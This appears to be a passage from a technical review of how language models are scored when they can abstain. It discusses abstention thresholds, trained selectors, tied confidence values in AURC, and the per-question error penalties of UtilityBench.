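The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7%, the mean of an 8% loss, a 16% gain and a 78% gain. Most of it comes from the 78% gain on Llama 3, a small model from 2024. Instructing Llama 3 to say "I don't know" when uncertain did much worse, and the model then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

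A model can abstain on the right questions and still abstain too rarely. Under the announced payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 70%, and none of the three models reached 70% accuracy on the answers it gave. GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. The forced guess also has a weakness, because a model that has just abstained may give a different answer from the one it would have given had it not abstained.

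### Training the model or checking its answers

If prompts don't make a model follow a threshold, developers can train it to abstain, or let it answer everything and filter its answers separately. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in October using Qwen3-14B, an open model, and scored both by right minus $t$.

For the first approach, the researchers used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, running four versions three times each. For the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector on 8,000 of its answers, labeled right or wrong, to estimate how likely a new answer was to be right. After calibration on separate questions, the system released an answer only if the estimate exceeded $t$. The main tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which had been used in the reinforcement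 learning.

On 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, the data set used for training, the selector did better than a calibrated filter on the model's own confidence. Averaged over the two thresholds, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Changing the version of reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. On 500 questions from a different data set, NQ-Open, the selector again beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains.

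Terven and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000, and the reinforcement learning started without any examples of good abstention. Moon cites earlier work in which models each trained for a single penalty could outperform an external filter when the penalty was high.

Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3, one of the small models, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at a new threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. The behavior was fragile in both versions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the first version's coverage from 1% to over 90%.

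A filter outside the model can't make that kind of mistake, since raising its threshold never releases more answers, but it can still release the wrong ones. When Moon calibrated a filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, it scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. Kamath and colleagues had found the same transfer problem with SQuAD.

### Tied confidences

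Filters and area measures both require ranking answers by confidence, but a language model that states its confidence in words or round numbers may use only a few values. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state better confidences, and in two of three runs the model ended up stating 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. The Brier score improved because 29% was closer to the model's actual accuracy than the near-certainty it had stated before, but the new confidences were nearly useless for ranking answers.

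Suppose Models A and B can state only two values, "high" for the five most confident answers and "low" for the rest. Each model then has one error in each group, so no measure should be able to tell them apart. But AURC needs a complete order, and software that sorts the answers has to break the ties somehow. If it keeps tied answers in the order in which they appear in the file, the same set of answers can give very different results:

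| Order within each tied group | AURC |
|---|---|
| Error first | 0.357 |
| As in Model A | 0.303 |
| As in Model B | 0.149 |
| Error last | 0.095 |
| Average over all orders | 0.200 |

The average is the fair figure because it equals the overall error rate, as it should for confidences that carry no information. Failure AUROC already counts ties as one half, so it gives 0.5 for both models in any file order. But ties limit how high it can go. If a model states "95%" for nine in ten of its right answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones, 81% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and failure AUROC can't exceed 0.595 even if all the remaining pairs are in the right order.

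With two confidence values, an operator is also limited to thresholds that give 50% or 100% coverage. Anywhere else on the risk-coverage curve, the system would have to choose at random among tied answers. Accepting tied answers at random adds errors at a steady rate, so a straight line between the two reachable points is correct for generalized risk. The line is not always correct for selective risk, which also divides by the changing coverage.

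### Errors of unequal harm

At a given threshold, a single penalty treats all wrong answers alike, whether they concern a film or a drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own penalty, $L_i$. The benchmark, from October, has 15,000 questions. Half are answerable, and half have missing or contradictory information, so the model should decline to answer them. A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses $L_i$ points. Refusing an answerable question loses $C$ points, normally 2, because the user must look for help elsewhere.

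For an answerable question, a model should answer when $p - (1-p)L_i \geq -C$, or

$$p \geq \frac{L_i - C}{1 + L_i}.$$

With $C = 0$ and $L_i = t/(1-t)$, this reduces to the stated threshold. One of the medical questions has a penalty of 14.56 for a wrong answer, so its threshold would be 0.81 if it were answerable. The median penalty is 2, the same as the normal penalty for declining, so the threshold is zero or below for about half of the questions. If such a question is answerable, even a wild guess is better than declining, which is the incentive that penalties for wrong answers were supposed to remove.

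UtilityAUC combines these marks with a confidence ranking. The evaluator keeps the $k$ most confident responses, replaces the others with refusals, and computes the average mark. UtilityAUC averages this result over all $k$, then rescales it so that the worst possible score is 0 and the best is 1. Before rescaling, a response at rank $j$ of $n$ has a weight of $(n-j+\tfrac{1}{2})/n^2$. AUGRC uses the same weights when the area under its curve is computed by joining the points with straight lines. UtilityAUC therefore ranks systems exactly as AUGRC does if every error carries the same penalty and the systems answer every question.

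Lei and colleagues prove that systems with equal AURC can differ in cost. Take two systems that give identical answers, including two wrong ones with costs $L_a < L_b$. The first system puts the cheap error at rank $r$ and the costly one at a later rank $s$, and the second swaps them. The sequence of right and wrong answers is the same, so accuracy and AURC are the same, and so is any other measure based on that sequence. A response loses $1/n^2$ of weight with each step down the ranking, so the first system's area is larger by

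$$\frac{(s-r)(L_b-L_a)}{n^2}.$$

The proof is short because a measure can't depend on costs that aren't among its inputs. The ranking reverses surprisingly easily. Suppose Models A and B receive the same ten answerable questions in the same order of confidence, with no penalty for refusals. The table gives the area before rescaling.

| Costs of errors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every question | 0.300 | 0.300 |
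| 10 for the question at confidence 0.80, otherwise 1 | 0.300 | −0.195 |
| 10 for the question at confidence 0.99, otherwise 1 | −0.555 | 0.300 |

Model B has the better AURC in every row. In the middle row, though, it is the wrong choice under the stated penalties, because its error at 0.80 is the harmful one.

Multiplying each error in AURC by its penalty doesn't fix this, because it ignores the value of right answers. In an example from the paper, one answer has a 10% chance of being right and a penalty of 0.1 if wrong, while another has a 90% chance and a penalty of 1. The expected penalties are 0.09 and 0.10, so a penalty-weighted AURC ranks the first answer higher. When the one mark for a right answer is included, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80, which reverses the order.

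### Results on UtilityBench

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions, 75.0%, but its UtilityAUC was only 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered 61.7% and had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. The main difference was that Gemini declined 91.9% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62.4%. Switching on reasoning in another model, MiMo V2.5, raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7% but lowered its UtilityAUC from 0.748 to 0.691, because the model then declined far fewer unanswerable questions.

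These results provide less evidence about unequal harm than the benchmark was meant to provide. Half of the questions call for a refusal, so a cautious model would do well even if every error carried the same penalty. Rescoring the models with equal penalties would show how much the separate penalties matter.

The main comparison also has extensive ties, because it assigns a confidence of 1 to every answer and 0 to every refusal. It therefore doesn't test whether a model ranks its heavily penalized errors low. Lei and colleagues average over all orders of tied responses, so the result doesn't depend on file order, but the ties still affect it. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions and gains $G$ per question compared with refusing everything, its area includes $(1-a/2)G$. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 43% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol 67%, so the same total gain counts about a fifth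 more for Gemini. In tests on 3,000 questions, using the models' stated confidences instead raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

### Who sets the costs

UtilityBench uses language models to set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question. A judge model compared four questions at a time and picked the ones on which a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Two models judged each set of four, and others judged it too if the first two disagreed. A statistical model then converted the choices from 18,750 sets into a single scale, on which penalties range from 0.07 to 105.

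The comparisons determine only the ratios between penalties, so Lei and colleagues chose the median penalty of 2 themselves, citing experiments in which people weighed monetary losses about twice as heavily as gains. It is unknown whether that ratio suits wrong answers about medicine or law, and doubling it would make every threshold stricter.

To check the models' ranking, 25 graduate students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models'. The rankings also agreed within each source of questions, so the correlation doesn't come only from a shared view that medicine matters more than trivia. But a rank correlation tests only the order of the penalties, whereas UtilityAUC depends on their size, and the largest is nearly 1,500 times the smallest.

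Evaluators must also choose the penalty for a needless refusal. The ranking of the 20 models barely changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 upward, where models that answer more, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, gain on the cautious ones. A company with plenty of support staff and one with none could therefore choose different models from the same results.
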